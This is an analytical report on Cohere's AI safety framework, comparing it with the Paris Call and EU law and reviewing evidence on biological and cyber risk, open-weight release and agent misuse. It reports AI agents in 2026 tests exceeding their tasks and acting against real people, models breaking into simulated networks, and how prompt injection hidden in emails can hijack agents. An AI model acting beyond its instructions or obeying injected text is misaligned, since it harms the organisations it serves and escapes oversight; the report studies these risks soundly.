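- **Red teaming:** Companies affirmed that they would use internal and external testers to look for "severe and novel threats". Cohere bases its exercises on "realistic use cases" and makes outside participation optional.
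- **Labelling AI-generated audio and images:** The framework does not address this. The omission matters less for a company that mainly sells text models, and Cohere has since signed the EU's code on the transparency of AI-generated content.

As with its framework, Cohere has measures for the practices that protect its systems or help customers use them, but it falls short where the signatories asked for a search for severe threats. The exception is its research programme, which supports work well beyond customers' needs.

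### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Cohere made a new promise on severe risks by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Nine other companies and six countries, including Canada, also signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories, who also include SaferAI, which ranked Cohere's framework last.

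The signatories agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, paying particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". In February 2025 Cohere had described much the same risks as speculative. By signing, its leaders endorsed evaluating models for these risks, though this does not prove that they now think a catastrophe is likely. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

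The Paris Call goes further than Cohere's framework on three practical matters:

- **Independent testing:** Signatories committed to following safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Developers also agreed to make it easier for qualified outside experts to evaluate their models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), from a Paraguayan newspaper. Cohere's framework guarantees outside testing only for security flaws.
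- **Warnings:** The declaration calls for "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes it. Cohere's framework contains no commitment to alert governments to such incidents.
- **Shutdown:** ABC Color reports that developers agreed to establish mechanisms for interrupting their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes this as a promise to shut systems down when things go wrong. On a customer's disconnected network, the customer would have to control the switch, because Cohere has no access.

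The Paris Call is less demanding than the Seoul pledge on thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. A company could let outsiders test its models and publish the results without deciding which result would stop a release. Signing the Call therefore does not make up for the thresholds missing from Cohere's framework.

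The declaration is also voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The French and Canadian governments published slightly different texts. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas where signatories see an urgent need for results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

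For Cohere, the Paris Call has an advantage over Amodei's September proposals because it came from governments and companies in several countries, including Canada and France, and Gomez had objected to a few large American companies writing the rules. It also names the Seoul commitments as part of its foundation, which makes it harder for any company that signed both to treat the earlier pledge as out of date.

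### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike the pledges made in Seoul and Paris. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. These companies must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Cohere has signed the code of practice that helps companies meet these duties, but the duties do not include setting thresholds for catastrophic risk.

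The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, including through adversarial testing, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act applies this label to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models. This definition is close to the Seoul definition of frontier AI and raises the same question about companies that trail the leaders.

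The EU's AI Act makes its definition easier to apply by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Sara Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds applies to this rule, but a company can at least tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

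By a rough estimate, Cohere's North Mini Code is unlikely to have crossed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or fragment of a word in the training data. If North Mini Code used all 30 billion of its parameters for every token, it would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. It would need even more tokens if it used only some of its parameters at a time.

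A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach the European Union's computation threshold for systemic-risk duties after training on about 17 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a large developer. Whether those duties already apply to Cohere depends on how much computation it used to train its largest Command models and whether the Commission has classified any of them separately. Cohere plans to spend part of its new funding on infrastructure for training larger models. If one of them reaches the threshold, European law could require Cohere to assess severe risks that it left out of its voluntary framework.

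## How strong is the evidence for severe risks?

In February 2025, Cohere could fairly say that nobody had shown language models making a biological attack much easier. The largest public laboratory trial since then found that they gave novices little benefit, though it used models from mid-2025. The evidence on cyberattacks has changed much more, because models tested in 2026 broke into simulated company networks without human help. Parts of the cyber threat now meet Cohere's own standard of known, measurable or observable risk, while an AI-enabled pandemic is still a forecast.

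### The paper behind Cohere's claim

Cohere complains that biorisk studies stop at access to information and lack a systematic comparison with the internet. These complaints rest partly on *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), in which Peppin, Reuel and colleagues review the published research. Cohere was therefore partly citing its own work, since three of the paper's thirteen authors worked there: Aidan Peppin and Sara Hooker of its research lab, and the co-founder Nick Frosst. Two more were at the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose researchers also gave Cohere feedback on the framework. Others worked at universities, including Stanford, MIT and Cambridge, or at the French developer Mistral AI. The paper later appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (Peppin et al., 2025).

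The review covers two ways AI might increase biological risk. One is that a chatbot could help someone find information and plan an attack. The review compares four studies of this. In the earliest, from 2023, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers saw potential for uplift. No group used the internet alone, so the study could not show what the chatbots had added.

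The other three studies did make that comparison. RAND, an American research organisation, asked 45 people to plan an attack, and those with a language model did not score significantly higher than those with only the internet. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biology PhDs, and found no statistically significant uplift from GPT-4. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish the sample size or make clear whether the result was significant.

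Cohere's own source therefore undercuts its complaint that the studies lacked a comparison, since three of the four compared a language model with the internet. Cohere could have criticised those three for being small or poorly documented. But small samples also make a finding of no effect less reliable, because a study of 45 people can easily miss a modest effect.

Cohere's other complaint was sound at the time. Peppin and colleagues found no study that tested whether better information helped anyone complete the later stages, such as acquiring materials, growing a pathogen and releasing it. OpenAI came closest by testing whether its o1 model could troubleshoot laboratory work. It concluded that o1 could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat but could not replace the hands-on skills that non-experts lack.

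The other concern in the review was specialised AI tools trained on biological data, which might help design more dangerous organisms. According to the review, these tools were unreliable outside simulations, lacked data, and required so much expertise that mainly states and skilled biologists could misuse them.

They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but that dismissing it would be irresponsible. They recommended studying the whole chain from idea to release and continually assessing new generations of models.

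### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. A random half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

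Participants received objectives but no instructions. They had to work out the methods, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment themselves. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The language-model group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with language models tended to get further through each procedure even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language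 model.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that a language model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a drop of about a quarter to more than a doubling. Very large uplift from these models looks unlikely, but the trial did not rule out smaller gains.

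The control group could use the internet, which directly addresses Cohere's complaint about comparisons. The trial only partly addresses the complaint about later steps. Participants did real laboratory work, but Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, tested the tasks separately and simplified some of them. They did not test whether anyone could acquire a dangerous pathogen or spread it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

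The result fits what Cohere wrote in February 2025 about the models of that period, but it is a weaker guide to those of late 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5, for example, for only about the last two weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

### What newer models might change

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models' mistakes contributed to the novices' failure in the trial. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reviewed participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. A common explanation had been that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which no chatbot can supply.

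In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them, about 21%, completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%.

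Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This makes greater uplift plausible, but it would take another laboratory trial to show how much the better advice helps. People who chose the wrong DNA might have failed later anyway, and those who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with.

Some of the same organisation's scientists doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their view deserves consideration because they have about sixty years of combined laboratory experience, but it is not experimental evidence. In the trial, cell culture proved easier for novices than expected, while the later tasks proved harder.

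Specialised tools have advanced too. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete virus genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that killed bacteria. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and because experts made them, the result is little evidence of what novices could do. But it weakens the review's 2024 assessment that biological tools were too unreliable to propose working designs.

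Peppin and colleagues also found no experimental research on the misuse of automated laboratories. In 2026, scientists in Shanghai described a laboratory where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some of its failures. The laboratory's demonstrations did not show that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

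Developers have become more worried. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were stepping up biological testing and restricting access to advanced abilities. AI executives and biosecurity experts increasingly expected biology to follow cybersecurity as a field that needed protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed up to £200 million to a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to Hindustan Times. These companies know their own models well, so their spending is some evidence that the risk is serious. But they also benefit from presenting their models as powerful, and their concern about future models doesn't show what current ones can do.

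According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a bioweapons project, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Evidence on cyber risk is easier to collect because the whole attack can take place on computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and tells models to break in. In its best-known range, "The Last Ones", the attack takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

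In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. The table shows results on AISI's ranges for the rest of the year.

| Reported | Model | Range | Completed runs that succeeded |
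|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
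| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The first two ranges have important weaknesses as evidence because their networks contain deliberate flaws, nobody defends them, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already given it access to.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planned route in. Two OpenAI models found routes anyway, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first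 time AISI used it. A typical successful run with the newer model cost $168.

Even this test fell short of a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, one of Windows' standard protections was off, and no security team was watching. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

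AISI tracks the pace of change by the length of task, measured in human working time, that models can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The exact rate is uncertain because the estimate is based on few long tasks, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

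AI's help to human attackers looks much less dramatic. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial for AISI with 157 people, half of whom had AI tools, between September 2025 and January 2026. Most of the gains were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

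The trial used 2025 models, which explains part of the difference. Refusals also slowed people down, and half of those with AI tools met at least one. The trial and the ranges also measure different things, since Aguirre and colleagues asked how much a model helps a person who does the work, while AISI asked what a model can do by itself. The person's skill matters less when the model can carry out the attack. Models cannot yet do this in biology, where someone still has to handle the materials or obtain a laboratory that can.

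### Incidents outside the tests

Some evidence now comes from real incidents. The Jakarta Post reports separate AI-assisted cyberattacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but does not say how much AI contributed. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several companies' chatbots to design explosive devices, among other purposes. These cases show that people misuse AI for serious ends, but not that the attacks would have failed without it.

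During 2026, AI agents being tested by several developers also reached outside systems without authorisation. In an incident at AISI, agents went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

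These incidents are relevant to loss of control, which Cohere grouped in 2025 with risks that developers "speculated" about. The agents exceeded their instructions, and skilled organisations failed to contain them at first. But people could still stop the tests, so the incidents fell far short of a complete loss of the ability to direct an AI system. They look more like the "excessive agency" that Cohere already lists among its deployment risks, but with more capable agents.

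### What now passes Cohere's test

The table applies Cohere's wording, "known, measurable, or observable today", to the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Risk | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into a weakly defended network | Models from at least three developers completed The Last Ones | Measured |
| A model breaks into a well-defended network | Two models solved Zero Energy, with no human defenders present | Partly measured |
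| People use AI in cyberattacks or to design weapons | Attacks on governments; militants' use of chatbots | Observed, but AI's contribution is unclear |
| Agents act beyond their operators' instructions | Several incidents in 2026 | Observed |
| A model helps a novice make a virus | No significant gain from mid-2025 models | Measurable, but not yet measured in the laboratory for 2026 models |
| An AI-enabled pandemic or a lasting loss of control | No known case | Forecast |

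Cohere does not require observed harm before testing for the risks it already covers. For example, it tests whether a model writes insecure code without waiting for a customer to suffer a breach. Treating network attacks the same way would mean testing whether a model can carry them out, now that reliable tests exist, even though a simulated break-in is not a severe harm and nobody has measured how often this ability would lead to a disaster.

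The cyber tests also meet more of Cohere's standards for good research than the early biorisk studies did. AISI states what the attacker starts with, follows the attack through many connected steps and publishes the limits of its results. The largest gaps are that the tests include no human defenders and don't establish how attackers would get access to a model without safeguards. Gomez's September warning that cyber offence was outpacing defence therefore has independent support, though the tests measure offence much better than the balance between offence and defence.

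Cohere's doubts hold up better for biology. The best experiment found no significant gain, and the case that the danger has since grown depends on expert judgement and on models' better performance at written tasks. The risk still counts as "measurable", and so qualifies for testing, because Hong and colleagues showed how to measure it. However, the evidence does not yet support a confident estimate of how much a 2026 model would help a novice.

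### How far behind is safe?

None of the results above comes from a Cohere model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the nearest guide to how quickly trailing developers catch up with the leaders. AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

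The gap depends on the test. On short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, but on The Last Ones it matched one almost seven months older. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already closed the gap. Tests the following month gave a more mixed picture. CAISI (2026), the American government's counterpart to Britain's AISI, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so, but it averaged only 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models.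 In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for about 20.

If the gap of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match the original Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Counting from AISI's December report, they would take until some time between April and July 2027 to match the models that solved Zero Energy. These dates are illustrations, since AISI cautions that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. The July result also does not cover biology.

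Trailing the leading developers therefore gives Cohere months of warning about severe risks rather than a lasting exemption from them. Cohere may take longer than that to catch up, because models trained for document search and office work might not develop strong hacking skills as quickly. But it now also sells coding models and agents, whose skills overlap more with those an attacker needs. Without test results, outsiders cannot tell how far behind Cohere is.

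Attackers could use another company's model instead only if that model would help them. The best closed models have safeguards and monitoring, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in CAISI's tests. A Cohere model released with open weights could add to the risk if it outperformed the other models available without effective safeguards, even if it trailed the best closed models.

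Other organisations have already built much of what is needed to test the cyber forecast. ExploitBench, the set of 41 software flaws, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Cohere could run it on each new model and publish the score without first accepting any particular view of catastrophic risk.

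## Does business use keep misuse rare?

Cohere rates malware and child sexual abuse material as unlikely harms because employers typically control how staff use company tools. That is a good reason to expect little misuse inside a bank or a ministry, but it doesn't apply to someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own. Cohere made that possible in May 2026 with its most powerful model at the time. AI agents also weaken the argument, because an outsider may be able to turn one against the company that runs it.

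### Why misuse is less likely at work

An employee who wants a chatbot to write malware has good reasons not to ask the one at work. The employer knows who is logged in, can record each request, and can dismiss or report the person who sent it. The tool may also be limited to one job, such as answering questions about leave. The employee would be less likely to be caught using a personal account with a consumer chatbot, and even less likely using a model that nobody monitors.

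Employers also have a contractual reason to enforce the rules. Cohere includes its Usage Policy in commercial agreements, so a company that tolerates violations could lose access to the product.

But employers can discipline only their own staff, and not everyone who uses a Cohere model works for the customer. Cohere lists customer support first among the uses in its framework, and also describes systems that answer questions from "internal and external stakeholders". A telecoms company's support assistant might be open to the public, like the consumer chatbots that Cohere says have a different risk profile. Its narrow task would still limit what people could do with it.

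Cohere gives no figures for how often people misuse its models at work. Even a very low rate could add up across many customers. If one in 100,000 employees tried to misuse a company tool each year, there would be 20 attempts a year among two million employees.

### Four ways to reach a Cohere model

With the hosted service, a customer's software sends requests to the model on Cohere's servers through an application programming interface (API). *Harm Prevention*, a page in Cohere's technical documentation, lists safeguards that include usage monitoring and a team that reviews use cases. People outside large companies can also use the hosted service. Developers can try Command A+ with a free trial key, and Cohere offers a public demonstration on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

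Other cloud companies also sell access to Cohere's models. On Oracle's service, for instance, customers choose between the strict and contextual modes, according to Oracle's *Add Safety Modes to Cohere Models in OCI Generative AI*. Cohere expects customers to arrange their own monitoring on such platforms, as it does for private deployments.

| Route | Who can use the model | Who can monitor use | Can Cohere withdraw access? |
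|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted API | Anyone with a key, including a free trial key | Cohere | Yes, by revoking the account |
| Another company's cloud | That company's customers and the people they let in | Mainly the customer | Probably only through the cloud company |
| Private deployment | The customer's staff and anyone else it lets in | The customer | By contract, but not remotely on a disconnected network |
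| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model and has the hardware | Whoever runs it | No |

Cohere says that customers usually run its models in their own environments, where it has no access to what they submit. It can both see misuse and cut off the user directly only on its hosted service. Its low ratings therefore depend largely on controls that other organisations operate.

### Which models anyone can download

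Cohere and its research lab have published model weights since early 2024. The table shows the main Command and Aya releases, along with the coding model North Mini Code. Aya is the lab's family of multilingual models.

| Weights published | Models | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Aya 101 | Apache 2.0 |
| March and April 2024 | Command R, Command R+ | Non-commercial |
| May and October 2024 | Aya 23, Aya Expanse | Non-commercial |
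| December 2024 | Command R7B | Non-commercial |
| March 2025 | Command A, Aya Vision | Non-commercial |
| July and August 2025 | Command A Vision, Command A Reasoning, Command A Translate | Non-commercial |
| May 2026 | Command A+ | Apache 2.0 |
| June 2026 | North Mini Code | Apache 2.0 |

The non-commercial releases came with a Creative Commons licence and an acceptable use policy. Command A+ uses Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to use, alter and redistribute a model for any purpose, including commercial ones. Gomez described this licence as a first for the company, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations*. It was a first for the Command family, but the research lab had already used Apache 2.0 for Aya 101.

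Cohere's Usage Policy does not cover copies of Command A+ that people download under the Apache licence. This makes little difference to a malware author, who would ignore either document. It matters more for lawful uses that Cohere's policy prohibits, such as certain automated decisions about employment, because Cohere has no contract with the downloader to enforce.

In late June 2026, the download page for the most compact version, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, showed 86,408 downloads in the previous month. The number of people who downloaded it was probably lower, since one organisation may download a model many times. Cohere could delete its own page, but not the copies people had already made. Somebody else has uploaded a copy of the full-precision version, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-bf16*.

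### Malware from an anonymous user

The malware row of Cohere's harm table looks different for a person who downloads Command A+ and runs it on a rented server.

| | Cohere's rating for business use | The same harm after an anonymous download |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Low, because employers control their tools | High that somebody tries, but uncertain how much the model helps |
| Severity | High to very high | High to very high |
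| Who might notice | The employer, or Cohere if it hosts the model | Possibly nobody until the malware spreads |
| Response | Block the user or revoke access | Investigate the crime and repair the damage |

The "high" in the second column is a judgement about attempts at misuse, not a measured rate of harm. Criminals already use AI, and some will probably try a capable model that is free to download. How much damage they do with Command A+ depends on how well it writes malware and what other tools they have. Cohere's framework combines attempts and harm in a single likelihood rating, which works only while a trusted employer controls users' access to the model.

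Most of Cohere's safeguards, including its blocklists, classifiers and human reviewers, operate around the model, so a person running a private copy can leave them out. The rest come from training. Cohere filters training data for toxic or harmful content and trains its models to refuse some requests. Cohere's *Safety Modes* states that protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, "cannot be adjusted". That applies to the settings Cohere offers customers, but someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to refuse less often.

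Data filtering is harder to reverse because the user has to supply whatever the model never learned. It offers less protection against malware than against abuse material, since malware relies on ordinary programming knowledge that a coding model needs. In October 2025 Cohere also announced a commitment to model signing, which lets recipients check that a model's files are genuine. This protects users from tampered copies but does not prevent misuse of the genuine model.

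Hardware is a modest obstacle to misuse. Command A+ runs on one Nvidia B200 or two H100s, expensive data-centre chips that people can rent from cloud providers. North Mini Code is much lighter. It uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, according to Cohere's *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026), and Cohere says it can run on local hardware. A separate malware rating would be especially useful for this model because Cohere trained it specifically for software engineering by agents.

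### The defence of open release

Frosst argued for releasing Command A+ by saying that technology empowers people only if they own it. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* quotes him as saying that this "only happens if things are open-sourced". A customer with its own copy can keep using the model if a foreign government restricts exports or a supplier goes bankrupt. Cohere also promotes the model to regulated industries as a way to own their data, infrastructure and model behaviour completely.

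Open weights also help outside researchers, including safety institutes. They can test a model without Cohere's permission or cooperation, repeat each other's experiments on the same version, and look for faults that a company might prefer not to publicise. But this improves safety only if somebody runs the tests and Cohere or its customers act on the results. Cohere cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, even if it fixes the next version.

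The remaining defence is that Command A+ adds little danger because attackers have other models. It scored just under 37 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* places it roughly level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. Two months after Command A+ was released, Kimi K3 became available as an open-weight model. It could complete a 32-step simulated network attack, so an attacker with the hardware to run it would have had little reason to prefer Cohere's model.

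Cohere's marketing is somewhat at odds with this defence. *Introducing Command A+* (2026) claims that the model outperformed "other leading open models" on the same index. If that is true, the release did add something to what people could download. A general index is also only a rough guide to how useful a model is to criminals. Command A+ scored 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a difficult test of command-line work, while Command A Reasoning had scored 3%. Better command-line skills help both programmers and attackers, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model carries out attacks.

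The defence is therefore plausible for Command A+ but not established. Cohere could strengthen it by publishing cyber test results alongside those of open models that were already available. Its launch post and model card for Command A+ contain no safety results.

### What tests have found

Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* (2024) reports results for these older models on BOLD, a bias benchmark whose nearly 24,000 prompts cover profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. Cohere concluded that both models showed a lack of bias. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an outside assessment, gave the company credit for reporting on societal risks but not for reporting adversarial tests, because BOLD does not show whether someone trying to misuse a model will succeed.

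In a more severe test in 2025, Cohere gave Command A prompts meant to draw out unsafe content in five categories, without the system instructions that a business would normally add. Another language model judged the answers. This set-up is closer to running downloaded weights than to using a well-managed company tool.

| Category | Safe answers from Command A | Safe answers from the updated Command R+ |
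|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 89.7% | 47.3% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 87.5% | 45.9% |
| Misinformation | 67.9% | 42.3% |
| Sexual content | 63.1% | 5.1% |
| Self-harm | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| Average | 70.4% | 30.2% |

Command A ranked third of the nine large models in the comparison, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 80.0% and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B at 71.4%. It improved substantially on Command R+, but one in eight of its answers to the child exploitation prompts was still unsafe. These figures do not show how often ordinary users receive unsafe answers, because the testers chose prompts likely to produce them. The evidence for Cohere's harm table also has a gap, since none of the five categories covers malware.

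In one test of present harms, Cohere had Command A summarise CVs, then changed the applicants' apparent race or gender and looked for meaningful differences in the summaries. It found none for gender, but about 1% of the checks for race failed. This result is more informative for an employer than the general literature behind Cohere's rating, though it might not hold for the employer's own applicants.

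There is little independent evidence on whether Cohere's models comply with harmful requests. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI models, rates how vulnerable models are to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their refusals. 0DIN's *Command R* gives the model of that name a risk score of 38.4%, which it classes as moderate, and lists 207 vulnerabilities. The rating draws on 16 randomly sampled evaluations, too few for a precise estimate. The rating shows that people can get around the model's refusals, but not how often they do so in practice.

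*Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), a study that used language models to write replies to online hate, reports that an older Command model produced hate speech and explicit language. The researchers then replaced it with Command R7B, which they described as safer. This observation was incidental to the study, and neither it nor the 0DIN rating covers Command A+, the model whose users Cohere has the least control over.

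### When the harmful instruction comes from outside

North, Cohere's platform for AI agents, connects models to a company's applications, workflows and data. An agent might read an incoming invoice, look up the supplier in a database and prepare a payment. These abilities make it more useful than a chatbot, but they also give attackers a way in, even when staff follow the rules.

An attacker can use prompt injection against an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The agent may mistake them for part of its task and use its own permissions to carry them out. The employee who started the task has done nothing wrong, so the employer's rules for staff would not stop the attack. In giving malicious use a low rating, Cohere assumes that the threat comes from the person typing the prompt.

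Small failure rates matter more for a busy agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's agent reads 10,000 outside documents a day and that one in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction. If the bank's defences stop 99% of these, about 36 will succeed each year. A successful attack might cause a few wrong entries in a spreadsheet or the loss of every customer's records, depending on what the agent can access. Separate permissions, payment limits and human approval would reduce the damage even when the agent failed.

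Cohere lists prompt injection and excessive agency as deployment risks, but none of the four harms in its table involves a compromised agent. An attack that compromised an agent would be a familiar type of harm that can be measured today, but the harm could still become very large. Cohere could add it to the table without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

The potential harm from misuse is likely to grow as agents improve, because customers have more reason to trust an agent that completes its work and may give it wider access. Command A+ scored 85% on the telecoms part of τ²-Bench, which tests how well a model uses tools to solve a simulated customer's problem, compared with 37% for Command A Reasoning. This higher score does not show that the newer model is better at rejecting a stranger's instructions.

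### HiddenLayer and AISLE

Cohere has added to its defences since publishing the framework. In June 2026 HiddenLayer, an American AI security company, announced a collaboration with Cohere to protect agents on North (HiddenLayer, 2026). While an agent is running, HiddenLayer's software looks for prompt injection, attacks on models and malicious use of tools, and it records interactions for auditors. This could give a customer some of the monitoring that Cohere cannot provide in a private deployment.

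HiddenLayer checked North against its own security standards before letting employees use it. This is modest evidence in the platform's favour, and HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in the result. The announcement includes no figures for how many attacks the software catches or how often it raises false alarms, so customers cannot use the announcement to estimate how much risk remains.

On 15 October, Cohere announced that it planned to buy AISLE, a company whose AI systems find and fix previously unknown software flaws. AISLE claimed to have found more than 500 new bugs in its first year, according to CNA's *Cohere moves to buy AI cybersecurity startup AISLE*. Twelve were in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts internet traffic for banks and governments. According to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle*, AISLE also claimed that it found 18 of the 24 flaws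 fixed in a new version of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and that models from Anthropic and OpenAI found none.

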